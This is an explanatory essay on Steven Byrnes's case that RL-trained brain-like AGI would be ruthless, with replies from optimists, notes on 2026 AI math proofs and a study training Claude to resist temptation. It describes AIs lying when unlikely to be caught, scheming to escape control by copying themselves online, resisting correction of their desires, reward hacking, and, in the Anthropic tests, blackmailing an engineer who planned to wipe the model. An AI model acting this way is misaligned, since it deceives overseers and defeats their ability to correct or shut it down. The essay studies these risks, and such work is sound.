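When the chance of getting caught is 50%, the AGI loses an average of 3 points by telling the lie, so it learns to avoid such lies. When the chance is 5%, it gains an average of 1.5 points, so it learns to tell them. The company could raise the penalty to 100 points, but lying would still increase the AGI's expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught was below 2%. As the AGI got better at predicting what its supervisors would check, it would find more lies that met this condition.

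Byrnes says that people who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s will recognise this ruthlessness. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game scored points by spinning in circles instead of finishing the race. Such cases are good evidence that agents exploit mistakes in a reward function, but weaker evidence about how an AGI would treat people, because the game had no people for the agent to harm.

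The obvious objection is that nearly all the minds we know of, human or artificial, aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that language models aren't ruthless because they imitate people, and people aren't because they have social instincts. He illustrates these instincts with the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn that queuing gets you ice cream and join only if they wanted some. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do what Ahmed is doing, especially if they liked him. Understanding other minds doesn't produce that pull by itself, since a hunter may understand a deer very well without feeling any pull to do what it does.

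### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, the pioneer of temporal-difference learning, suggest a different answer in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future AI to learn mostly from its own experience, and Byrnes agrees. They suggest basing the reward on measurements of the world. It might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fit, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use this to adjust which measurements counted.

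Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025) that a capable agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise forever and prevent them from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish might steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

Silver suggested on a podcast that an AI could notice when people were distressed and change course, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes objects that the AI could get a higher score by forcing people to show signs of happiness. He also doesn't think it helps to let users adjust the mixture of measurements, because the system would still be choosing from what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit" if every possible mixture leads to something terrible.

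He generalised the argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025). He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI outwardly does and on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, including those based on human ratings. Such a function cannot penalise a lie that leaves no visible sign, and if the lie also helps the AI to score well, training encourages it.

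Byrnes expects the result to be an AI that schemes, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. For instance, it might secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could make money and buy computing power. This would help with almost any goal, from winning video games to writing a great scientific paper. The argument therefore doesn't assume that the AI wants reward for its own sake, an assumption Turner disputes.

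Developers could set traps for the AI by giving it tempting chances to break the rules and secretly watching what it does. Byrnes compares this to guards repeatedly catching a prisoner trying to escape and punishing him harshly. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still walk out, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him like prison.

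The comparison is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. An AI punished from the start might never come to want to break rules. Byrnes answers that no supervisor catches everything, so the AI will also learn from the times it got away with something. How much it learns from them presumably depends on how often it gets away with things, which he doesn't estimate. He also admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often misses the strategy that would earn the most reward.

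Byrnes and Pope disagree about whether an AI would more easily learn to always be honest or to lie whenever nobody will notice. Pope expects constant honesty to be easier because it is simpler. Byrnes points out that game-playing agents can learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue. He even expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" first, because it can observe people getting annoyed.

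Programmers already deal with bad behaviour by changing the reward function or the training and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for years and make companies a lot of money, but to stop working once an AI can foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it. Programmers might also reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes grants that this could make an AI less dangerous, but thinks it would also prevent the long-term planning that makes AGI worth building.

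### Where human kindness might come from

Byrnes thinks people escape this problem partly because their reward function also depends on what they are thinking. For example, people can't stop fearing a spider by closing their eyes, because a Thought Assessor keeps setting off the alarm as long as they think the spider is there.

Byrnes proposes that caring about people works in much the same way. For example, a woman might get a text message from her brother, who has just lost his job. When she was a baby, innate circuits in her brainstem responded to faces, voices and touch, and trained a Thought Assessor to detect when she was thinking about a person. Her brother's message is now enough to activate it. As in Byrnes's account of shame, she then faintly feels what her brother seems to feel, and an innate circuit turns that feeling into reward or punishment.

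The effect is stronger if he seems important to her, and it reverses if she sees him as an enemy. It also matters whether he is thinking about her. *Social drives 1* (November 2025) uses these distinctions to define four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when he is happy and bad when he suffers | Approval Reward: it feels good when he is pleased with her and bad when he isn't |
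| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when he suffers | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with him |

Sympathy Reward makes her want to help her brother. Approval Reward has less obvious effects, which Byrnes describes in *Social drives 2* (also November 2025). If her boss makes a confusing remark and she realises an hour later it was a compliment, she gets the reward at that moment, although nothing around her has changed. She can also get a weaker version by imagining that people she admires can see her now. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks this is what we call pride. If the people she admires value honesty, she will come to take pride in being honest.

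On this theory, people can behave well even when nobody could find out. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a distant planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would know, but he wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering immediately feels bad. An AGI that had lost reward only for getting caught would not have that reason to refuse.

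It is still puzzling that the bad feeling lasts, because one might expect the brain to learn that harming people (or aliens) who are far away has no consequences. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates its sense of what counts as a person only when real people are present, so people learn compassion from those around them and don't unlearn it when they are alone.

Much of this is guesswork, and Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. In his theory, sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuit, so one might expect them to be strong or weak together. But a reader of *Social drives 2* reported having almost no concern for others and a very strong need to be liked. Byrnes guessed that the concern was there but went unnoticed, or that the reader had found it so painful that they had learned to avoid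 it. Either may be true, but a theory that can explain people whether or not the two drives match in strength is hard to test with cases like this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can learn to care about a particular person through reward. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports that its psychologists linked another person's happiness to a reward for the participants, who began to care more about that person and still did after the rewards stopped. This doesn't show that an AGI could learn to care in the same way, because the participants presumably already had ordinary social instincts.

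### Two routes to a safer AGI

*Two paths forward* describes two approaches, which might overlap. Developers of a "controlled AGI" would choose a specific goal for it, then use the reward function and other tools to make it pursue that goal. For example, one proposal is to find the concept "human flourishing" in an AGI's mind and make it intensely attractive. Developers of a "social-instinct AGI" would instead give it innate drives modelled on the ones that make people kind, and let it develop its own values from there.

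By July 2026, when Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was much more pessimistic about controlled AGI. He doesn't know how to make a ruthless AGI pursue a complicated goal expressed in ordinary language. Simple goals are easier to install but dangerous. Suppose researchers ask an AGI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. If its goal is for them to be pleased with its answer today, it will try to convince them that the plan works, whether or not it does. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, it might take over the world and brainwash them.

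Byrnes wouldn't copy human instincts wholesale either, because an AGI doesn't need teenage angst or bloodlust. Sympathy Reward on its own could also be disastrous. An AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. People rarely want to do such things to their friends. Byrnes credits Approval Reward, which makes them care what their friends would think of it. He therefore wants something like both rewards in an AGI.

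Byrnes thinks the AGI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Spite seems easy to leave out, since programmers could fix the setting so that the AGI saw everyone as a friend. But the AGI would understand other people's feelings partly by echoing them, and it might do this badly if it lacked a major human emotion.

Programmers also have to define whom the AGI should care about. A person's brain relies on faces, voices and touch. These cues reliably pick out family members and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies. With a poor definition, an AGI might leave out humans or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

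Byrnes has also gone back and forth on whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be so sure of getting away with a lie that it never pictured getting caught. But people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though neither would report them. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But even Lee depended on other people in a way that a superintelligence might not.

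### Should an AGI's desires keep changing?

By default, a brain-like AGI's desires would keep changing in response to reward for as long as it ran, as people's do. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* finds serious problems both with programmers letting this continue and with their stopping it.

If reward keeps shaping the AGI's desires, they will eventually fit the reward function very closely, including its mistakes. Suppose an AGI starts out wanting to help people and gets some of its reward from their ratings. Each time flattery earns it a good rating, it comes to want ratings a little more. Eventually it might kidnap the raters' families to get better ratings.

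Programmers could try to stop the updates while the AGI still wanted to help. Byrnes thinks stopping them all at a fixed time is too crude. If the AGI learns "don't get caught" before it learns "don't mislead", for example, there may be no good moment to stop. Blocking only certain changes might work better.

But the AGI would keep learning about the world, and its idea of "helping" would change as it did. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith might make him happier, but he doesn't want anyone to do that, so it is unclear whether it would help him. A person can think about the case from several angles and notice how each one feels, because their social instincts still respond. An AGI with a fixed desire to "help" but no such instincts wouldn't have those feelings to guide it. Byrnes suggests that it might choose almost at random, or replace the old concept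 with new ones that it didn't care about.

Byrnes argues that language models already give sensible answers about strange situations because their training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these situations aren't really new to them. He is concerned with changes as great as those between ancient Egypt and today. One commenter doubted that people cope well with such changes either, since we no longer worship Ra as the ancient Egyptians would have thought we should.

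An AGI might also prevent its programmers from shaping its desires. It could avoid any experience that would change what it wanted, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. This would be welcome if its desires were already good, but an AGI with bad desires could avoid correction the same way.

As another commenter pointed out, an AGI could have both problems at once, exploiting mistakes in its reward function while misunderstanding the things it was meant to value, so a compromise may not avoid either. The human brain may have a partial solution, if Byrnes is right that it updates compassion only when other people are present. He doesn't claim to know how to build this into an AGI, and in July 2026 he wrote that he was still struggling with two related dilemmas.

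### Cruelty, status and culture

People with ordinary social instincts have kept slaves and cheered at executions, so it may seem reckless to give an AGI anything similar. Byrnes's own theory supports this worry. If another person's suffering feels bad, helping is one way to feel better, but looking away is often easier. People can also decide that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or actually fine, or they can stop seeing the sufferer as a person. Fiske (2009) discusses brain research consistent with this last possibility in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, and argues that people have to recognise another mind before they can empathise with it.

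Approval Reward has its own bad effects. It leads people to chase status, take credit and dodge blame. Powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers because approval feels good, and the people around them flatter them more because approval from the powerful feels especially good. An AGI with the same drive and much more power might find it easy to arrange for constant admiration.

One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thought at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button that hurts the aliens. The reader argued that people behave well largely because they need each other and because society usually catches those who don't. The reader added that states and companies did terrible things where no higher power could punish them, as in the colonisation of Africa. Byrnes agreed, and said he uses human kindness only to show that a reward function can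 produce it.

That is enough to justify studying the human reward function, but programmers would need to copy someone who would stay kind with almost unlimited power, and nobody has ever had that much. Byrnes once asked a chatbot for people whom absolute power hadn't corrupted. Its suggestions included Marcus Aurelius and Nelson Mandela, but he admits he doesn't know much about any of the people it named.

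Another reader argued that the most valuable parts of morality come from culture. For most of history, hardly anyone objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffering every day. Attitudes changed because people reasoned about morality, wrote down their conclusions and taught them to others, while their instincts stayed much the same. An AI can learn all this from text. The reader would rather have the world ruled by something with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

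Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that they do so selectively. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. He also thinks that every moral movement appeals to some feeling that people already have, such as compassion or indignation, and that nobody campaigns for a goal that appeals to no such feeling, such as trees having an even number of leaves.

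This is a good reply to the idea that culture could make a brain-like AGI care about people even if its reward function gave it no reason to. But the history of slavery shows that the same drives can support very different moral views. If programmers copied those drives into an AGI, much would still depend on its later experience, perhaps including who it thinks deserves compassion. Byrnes accepts that experience matters, and says that an identical twin of Mandela who had lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals. But he claims that no upbringing can make up for a bad enough reward function.

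### Reward function design in 2026

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of reward function design. He complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what to reward, and the rest is on how to maximise reward. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists interested in AI, who mostly study how the brain learns from rewards. Other neuroscientists study innate drives, as in the experiments on lonely mice, but we can't learn much about pride from mice.

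Engineers have had trouble with far simpler reward functions. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts typically adjust a reward function by hand until the agent performs well. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI can hide its faults.

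Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people's reward functions often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, someone saving up for a holiday might reward an AI for increasing their bank balance, and then find that it won't let them buy the tickets. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training tasks make training more likely to produce an AI that thinks about how to get reward, even if such thinking was very rare at the start. If real systems behave the same way, mistakes in the reward function will matter more as training becomes more varied.

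Byrnes has also published *Reward Function Design*, a collection of ideas for people who want to work on the problem. One commenter proposes a much simpler reward function that would make an AI risk-averse, and argues that its simplicity makes reward hacking easy to prevent. A cautious AI might prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. It wouldn't necessarily care about anyone, though, so people would have to keep making cooperation the safer choice.

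A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thinks work on language models has the same gap. Developers often have one model score another's answers against a written set of principles, and researchers study the results. The commenter sees little research on how different rewards would change the models.

Byrnes's latest proposal, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is tentative. He imagines that a company has built a ruthless brain-like AGI, that competitors are at most a year or two behind, and that the programmers ask him what to do. He would try to give the AGI the character of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", someone who loves a subject so much that getting it right is part of their self-image, and who tells others the truth about it even when it is unwelcome. An AGI with that sort of pride might give an honest opinion on how to make more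 powerful AI safe, and Byrnes would then let it work out what to do next. He still expects that this scenario would probably end in human extinction.

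## Do language models weaken the pessimistic conclusion?

Byrnes's forecast is about a kind of AI that nobody has built. The AIs that people use now are language models, and most of them behave fairly well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". The author would find it a close call whether to choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection or those that a median human would reach. But the author still doesn't expect more powerful AI to be safe automatically. Some optimists think language models give us good reason to expect that it will be.

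### Is judging easier than doing?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Millidge (2024) argues the reverse in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, often reasons from the brain, as Byrnes does. He started from a remark in a paper on training language models with human feedback, which suggested that the part of a system that judges answers usually generalises better to new cases than the part that writes them.

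The judging part can be very simple. Developers often make a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, by adding one small layer to a large language model. It works well even though they put little effort into training it. A judge can also be cautious. If an AI can't tell whether people would approve of a plan, it can assume that they wouldn't and will usually do fine. Caution helps much less when an AI lacks a skill, such as knowing how to build a bridge.

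Millidge also appeals to computer science, where checking a solution often takes far less work than finding one, as in sudoku. He thinks the same is true of life in general. Most people can tell that a world without malaria would be better, but very few can do much to bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

The children are a weaker example than they seem, because toddlers only have to know their own wants. An aligned AI has to care about what other people want, which toddlers often don't. Soares would also accept most of Millidge's argument, since he expects a capable AI to understand human wishes and doubts only that it will be motivated by them.

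Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how developers could instil values in an agent that both plans and learns habits from reward, partly because he doesn't fully understand how human motivation works. He also warns that an AI trained hard against a reward model may find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Do people get their values from language?

Millidge (2023), in *Computational anatomy of human values*, credits Byrnes with inspiring many of his ideas but disagrees with him about where human values come from. Innate rewards are strong when someone is hungry or cold, but most people in rich countries are neither for most of the day, so their innate rewards leave them a lot of freedom. Millidge thinks that they then act largely on an idea of what they should do, absorbed from their culture.

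On Millidge's account, the brain learns concepts such as "fairness" while learning to predict what people say, much as a language model does. Concepts that often occur together end up close together in the brain's picture of the world, and good or bad feelings about one spread to its neighbours. He explains propaganda this way. If a politician mentions a new tax often enough alongside things voters already love, some voters will start to like the tax.

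He saw something similar in ChatGPT, which in 2023 would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that anyone had trained it on ratings of such songs, and thought it had more likely learned a general political preference and applied it to a new case. The example supports his claim that training can generalise widely, but it also shows that a model may generalise something its developers never meant to teach it.

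If people learn their values mostly from language, an AI could learn them from the same text, and nobody would have to copy the brainstem. Millidge thinks the AI might even turn out better than people, because human drives often conflict with the values people profess, and the AI could follow those values instead of the drives.

Byrnes has replied that someone who is warm and well fed still gets innate rewards, for example from impressing friends. But he said much of the disagreement was about AI rather than the brain. He expects language models trained on human feedback to stop improving before they become dangerous, and he thought Millidge expected them to become AGI. If he expected that too, he said, he would agree with Millidge about what to study and would probably stop studying the hypothalamus. Millidge didn't think they were imagining such different machines. He expects a language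 model to be the centrepiece of an AGI, which developers would then train by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks.

A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* makes a related argument for optimism. Innate rewards depend on simple sensations, such as sweetness, which soft drinks can easily trigger. A goal that refers to a concept, such as another person's health, should hold up better in new situations. If developers can state an AI's goals in ordinary language, they may avoid this problem, which evolution couldn't, but they would still have to make the AI adopt those goals.

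### Three hopes

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes summarises Millidge's argument and considers three ways to defend it. One is that people will stay involved in everything AIs do, so they can tell an AI what they think whenever it discovers something that raises a new moral question.

He is happy with how people use language models now, which he compares to word processing. The software makes people more productive, and they decide which ideas are worth keeping. He can imagine AI tools making alignment researchers 50% more productive. But some plans assume a tenfold improvement, or AIs that replace the researchers, and he thinks only the more dangerous kind of AI could do that. These plans would require solving alignment before the AI could help solve it.

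*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It argues that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, an automated researcher with human-level ability could too, and that such a researcher is now in sight. At the start of 2025, people wrote most of the research code by hand. By the end of the year, Claude was writing almost all of it, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. That is already much more than a word processor does, though someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

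A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that harmless language models could do the safety work on more dangerous successors. Byrnes answered that plenty of capable humans could already be doing this work, but perhaps a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement learning agents more powerful as into making them safe. He saw no reason why companies would set different priorities when the researchers are AIs. Even if he is right, cheap AI labour would still let the few people who care about safety get much more done.

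People might also keep up because progress is slow. Another commenter cited an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, making a model 10% more accurate takes about seven times as much computing power (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can find its faults and correct them before training the next.

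Byrnes replied that this describes only one way of improving. Language models have improved because people gave them more layers, more data and better training, whereas humans advanced with much the same brains. An AI that could learn as humans did might improve a great deal without anyone training a larger model. The commenter agreed that this would be frightening but expected some warning. Byrnes doesn't rule that out, since he thinks the transition could take a couple of years.

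The next hope is that an AI's good motives will survive whatever it discovers. Suppose a company asks an AI to design a protein. The AI could invent many clever methods for the task without also looking for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Soares doubts that developers can get the first behavior without the second. He thinks inventing new methods requires an AI to reflect on its own thinking, which will lead it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes isn't sure, and says he would need to know more about how the AI worked.

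He is more confident that an obedient AI wouldn't be enough. He points to research on dangerous viruses, which governments often fund and whose risks he thinks far outweigh its benefits. An obedient AI would help with the research. To prevent a disaster, an AI would have to persuade officials that they were wrong, and the outcome would then depend on its own judgment. Millidge's argument is about AIs that follow human preferences, so it offers little reassurance about an AI whose job is to change them. This is a good objection to relying on obedience, but it doesn't show that an AI's motives wouldn't persist.

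Finally, developers might do better than Ev by finding a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AI's mind and making it the goal. Byrnes adds that this wouldn't produce an AI that lets people correct it, so the developers would have to choose the right concept and make it the goal properly the first time.

### Imitation or consequentialism

Byrnes also has to explain why language models behave well, since nobody gave them social instincts. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he attributes this to imitative learning. A pretrained model acts by writing what it predicts a person would write, and it isn't ruthless because most of the people it imitates aren't.

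He claims that humans and animals can't learn in this way. A woman may be able to predict what her husband is about to say, but her prediction is about sounds. To say it herself, she has to send commands to the muscles of her larynx, and there is no automatic way to convert the predicted sounds into those commands. A language model doesn't need to convert anything, because the word it predicts is the word it writes.

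Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from pretraining. He cites three 2025 papers, by Karan and Du, Venhoff and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues, that play down what models gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A commenter objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so the papers may be out of date. In reply to someone else, Byrnes said that a company could use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining without coming close to erasing the influence of pretraining.

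He argues from this that superintelligence will probably be ruthless by default, whatever happens to language models. He expects them to go on relying mainly on imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If someone does find out how to take language models much further, he thinks it will be only by making them choose actions for their consequences.

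An optimist might reply that people don't get far beyond their training either. Most of us do what others have done before, and even a leading scientist usually goes only one step further. Byrnes accepts this about individuals. But people as a group have gone much further, and he thinks an AI that could do the same would be worth so much money that someone is bound to build it.

Several readers asked why imitation and consequentialism should be the only options. One pointed out that people constantly learn from small surprises, which is neither copying someone nor pursuing a goal. Byrnes said that if another general approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a fairly weak argument for such a strong claim, and it doesn't rule out mixtures. An AI could learn most of its motives by imitation and many of its skills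 by trial and error, which is roughly how companies already train language models.

### AIs in a sealed box

In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to show what he thinks language models lack. Millions of them live in a virtual world inside a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans developed new sciences and technologies over a similar period, but he thinks language models as we know them could not.

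Language models would need somewhere to keep what they learned. If they kept it as text in their context windows, they would have to use whole new fields of knowledge without any change to their weights. Byrnes compares this to trying to invent linear algebra with a long series of workers who have never heard of it, each of whom works for an hour, leaves notes for the next, and is fired. People need far more than an hour to get used to the subject's connected ideas, so however good the notes were, nobody would understand enough within the hour to add anything.

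The models could instead keep updating their weights, but then something would have to decide which new ideas were worth learning. One reader suggested letting a model think for a long time, then training it on its best work. Byrnes expects some of that work to contain mistakes. Training would make the model more confident in them, and the model would build on them in the next round. After enough rounds, it would get "dumber not smarter". He assumes companies are already trying this method, and says that if it does lead to superintelligence, that might be good news.

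He concludes that the box needs a way to test ideas by their results. Over the centuries, more of what the models knew would come from this process rather than from human text. Their niceness came from the text, so he expects it to fade.

The mathematicians in their locked building seem to be a counterexample, because they keep their ideas in order without any outside test. Byrnes would say that their brains use reinforcement learning too. When a proof strategy fails for a mathematician called Bob, he becomes less likely to try it on a similar problem. But Bob can learn this way for his whole career without becoming ruthless. Something about him keeps his motives stable while he learns, and perhaps a language model could acquire it.

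### Could AIs copy human restraint?

One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made this objection in detail. People invent things to achieve their goals, but they usually care about others while they do it. A model that imitated people well enough might learn to invent things in the same restrained way. If so, researchers might not need to work out how social instincts arise in the brain, because imitation would copy their effects.

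Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he will be after the month, but not the way he changes in between. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory would learn the subject and the mistakes beginners tend to make. Byrnes doesn't think it would learn how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet.

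If he is right, imitation alone won't produce inventors. But his reply is about what language models can do, whereas the objection was mainly about their motives. Developers might add a new way of learning to a model that already has a good character, and we would still need to know whether that character would last.

Another commenter thought there was a more than 50% chance that companies could train a model to be decent, keep reinforcing this as it learned, and end up with "nice AIs", but was less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes asked where the training data would come from. He complained that people who work on language models tend to assume someone will solve continual learning, without thinking about how. In his view, any solution will need some objective to keep the learning on track, and with enough learning the AI will come to pursue that objective ruthlessly.

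The commenter suggested making character training a permanent part of the process. Some simple arithmetic shows what difference this might make. Call the original training data one unit, and suppose all of it supports good character. The AI then learns from n more units of its own. If a fraction c of the new data is character training, the share of all the data that supports good character is:

(1 + cn) / (1 + n)

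| New units of data | Share with no further character training | Share if 10% of new data is character training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 19% |
| 99 | 1% | about 11% |
| 999 | 0.1% | about 10% |

Without more character training, the share falls towards zero, as Byrnes expects. With it, the share never falls below 10%.

However, the character training's influence may not match its share of the data. If the other 90% rewards the AI for cheating when nobody is looking, the character training might only teach it to behave well when it recognises a test. Someone also has to judge whether its behaviour in entirely new situations is good. The commenter suggested that the AI could do this itself by checking each change against the values it already has, much as people do when they notice that a career has started to make them callous. This would work as long as the AI's values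 remained good enough to judge the next change, but nobody knows how long that would be.

### What the 2026 proofs show

Byrnes noted in January 2025 that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing conjecture. AI has since proved two famous ones. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which researchers take to mean that no fast method can always do it. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis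 in November, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that language models only imitate, because nobody had proved either conjecture before and so there was no proof to copy. Byrnes never held that version. He says that language models have deep as well as broad understanding, and he rejects the label "stochastic parrots", which implies that they merely repeat patterns in text. But he said in February 2026 that language models would never get far beyond human data as long as they relied mainly on imitation. A new construction for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years is at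 least a large step beyond that data.

He could point out that both proofs have Lean versions, so they are poor evidence about subjects such as law or philosophy, which have no such checker. But Lean only checks whether steps are valid, not whether they are useful. A student could fill a notebook with true statements about prime numbers and get no closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Finding a long proof means choosing the few steps worth taking from a vast number of valid ones. That requires much of what Byrnes calls discernment, so the AI that found the Unique Games construction presumably had a good deal of it.

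Some of the discernment behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was human. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the approach without him, though it does suggest that the people guiding an AI may fall behind it. Lean could still confirm that the proof was right, but if an AI got ahead of its supervisors on a question of ethics or business strategy, they would have nothing like Lean to check its answer.

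Neither result passes the sealed-box test. Mathematicians had posed both problems and spent decades developing ideas about them that the AIs could learn from. In the box, the AIs would have to decide for themselves which questions were worth asking and build one new field on another for centuries. The proofs are at most an early part of that test, though they make it harder to believe that AIs could never do this.

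They are also weak evidence about motives. Byrnes says he is happy for ruthlessly goal-directed AIs to play chess or design computer chips. An AI could be an excellent mathematician whether it cared about people or only about producing proofs that the Lean proof checker accepts.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

To get evidence about an AI's motives, we need tests in which it can gain something by behaving badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such tests. They put Anthropic models in fictional situations where a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. In one version of the blackmail test, the AI learns from company emails that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

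Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. To reduce this, the researchers first generated many similar situations, kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as in the tests.

They then changed how they produced the examples by telling the AI to think carefully about its role and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed this instruction before training. In the new examples, the AI explained its ethical reasons instead of merely ignoring the temptation. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

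Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a very different set of conversations, in which the user had the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, with no temptation of its own and no actions to take. This set contained 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the larger set of temptations. The model trained on it also did best overall on a broader automated test of behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate went back up to 19%.

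| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | about 1% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

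This is good evidence for Millidge's view that a model can apply what it has learned about values to unfamiliar situations. The training carried over from advising a stranger to not blackmailing an engineer, which is quite a different situation. The result also fits his claim that people learn values largely through language, since the explanations mattered more than the examples of good behaviour.

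Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail happened because the model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, not because reinforcement learning had taught it to be ruthless. When it had to act by itself, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Byrnes says imitation makes language models decent because people are mostly decent, but people also write about villains, and a model can imitate those as well.

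In the sealed box, the improvement would have to survive further learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model by reinforcement learning, and the versions that had first read about the constitution stayed ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning was meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Byrnes is worried about learning that rewards success regardless of character. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

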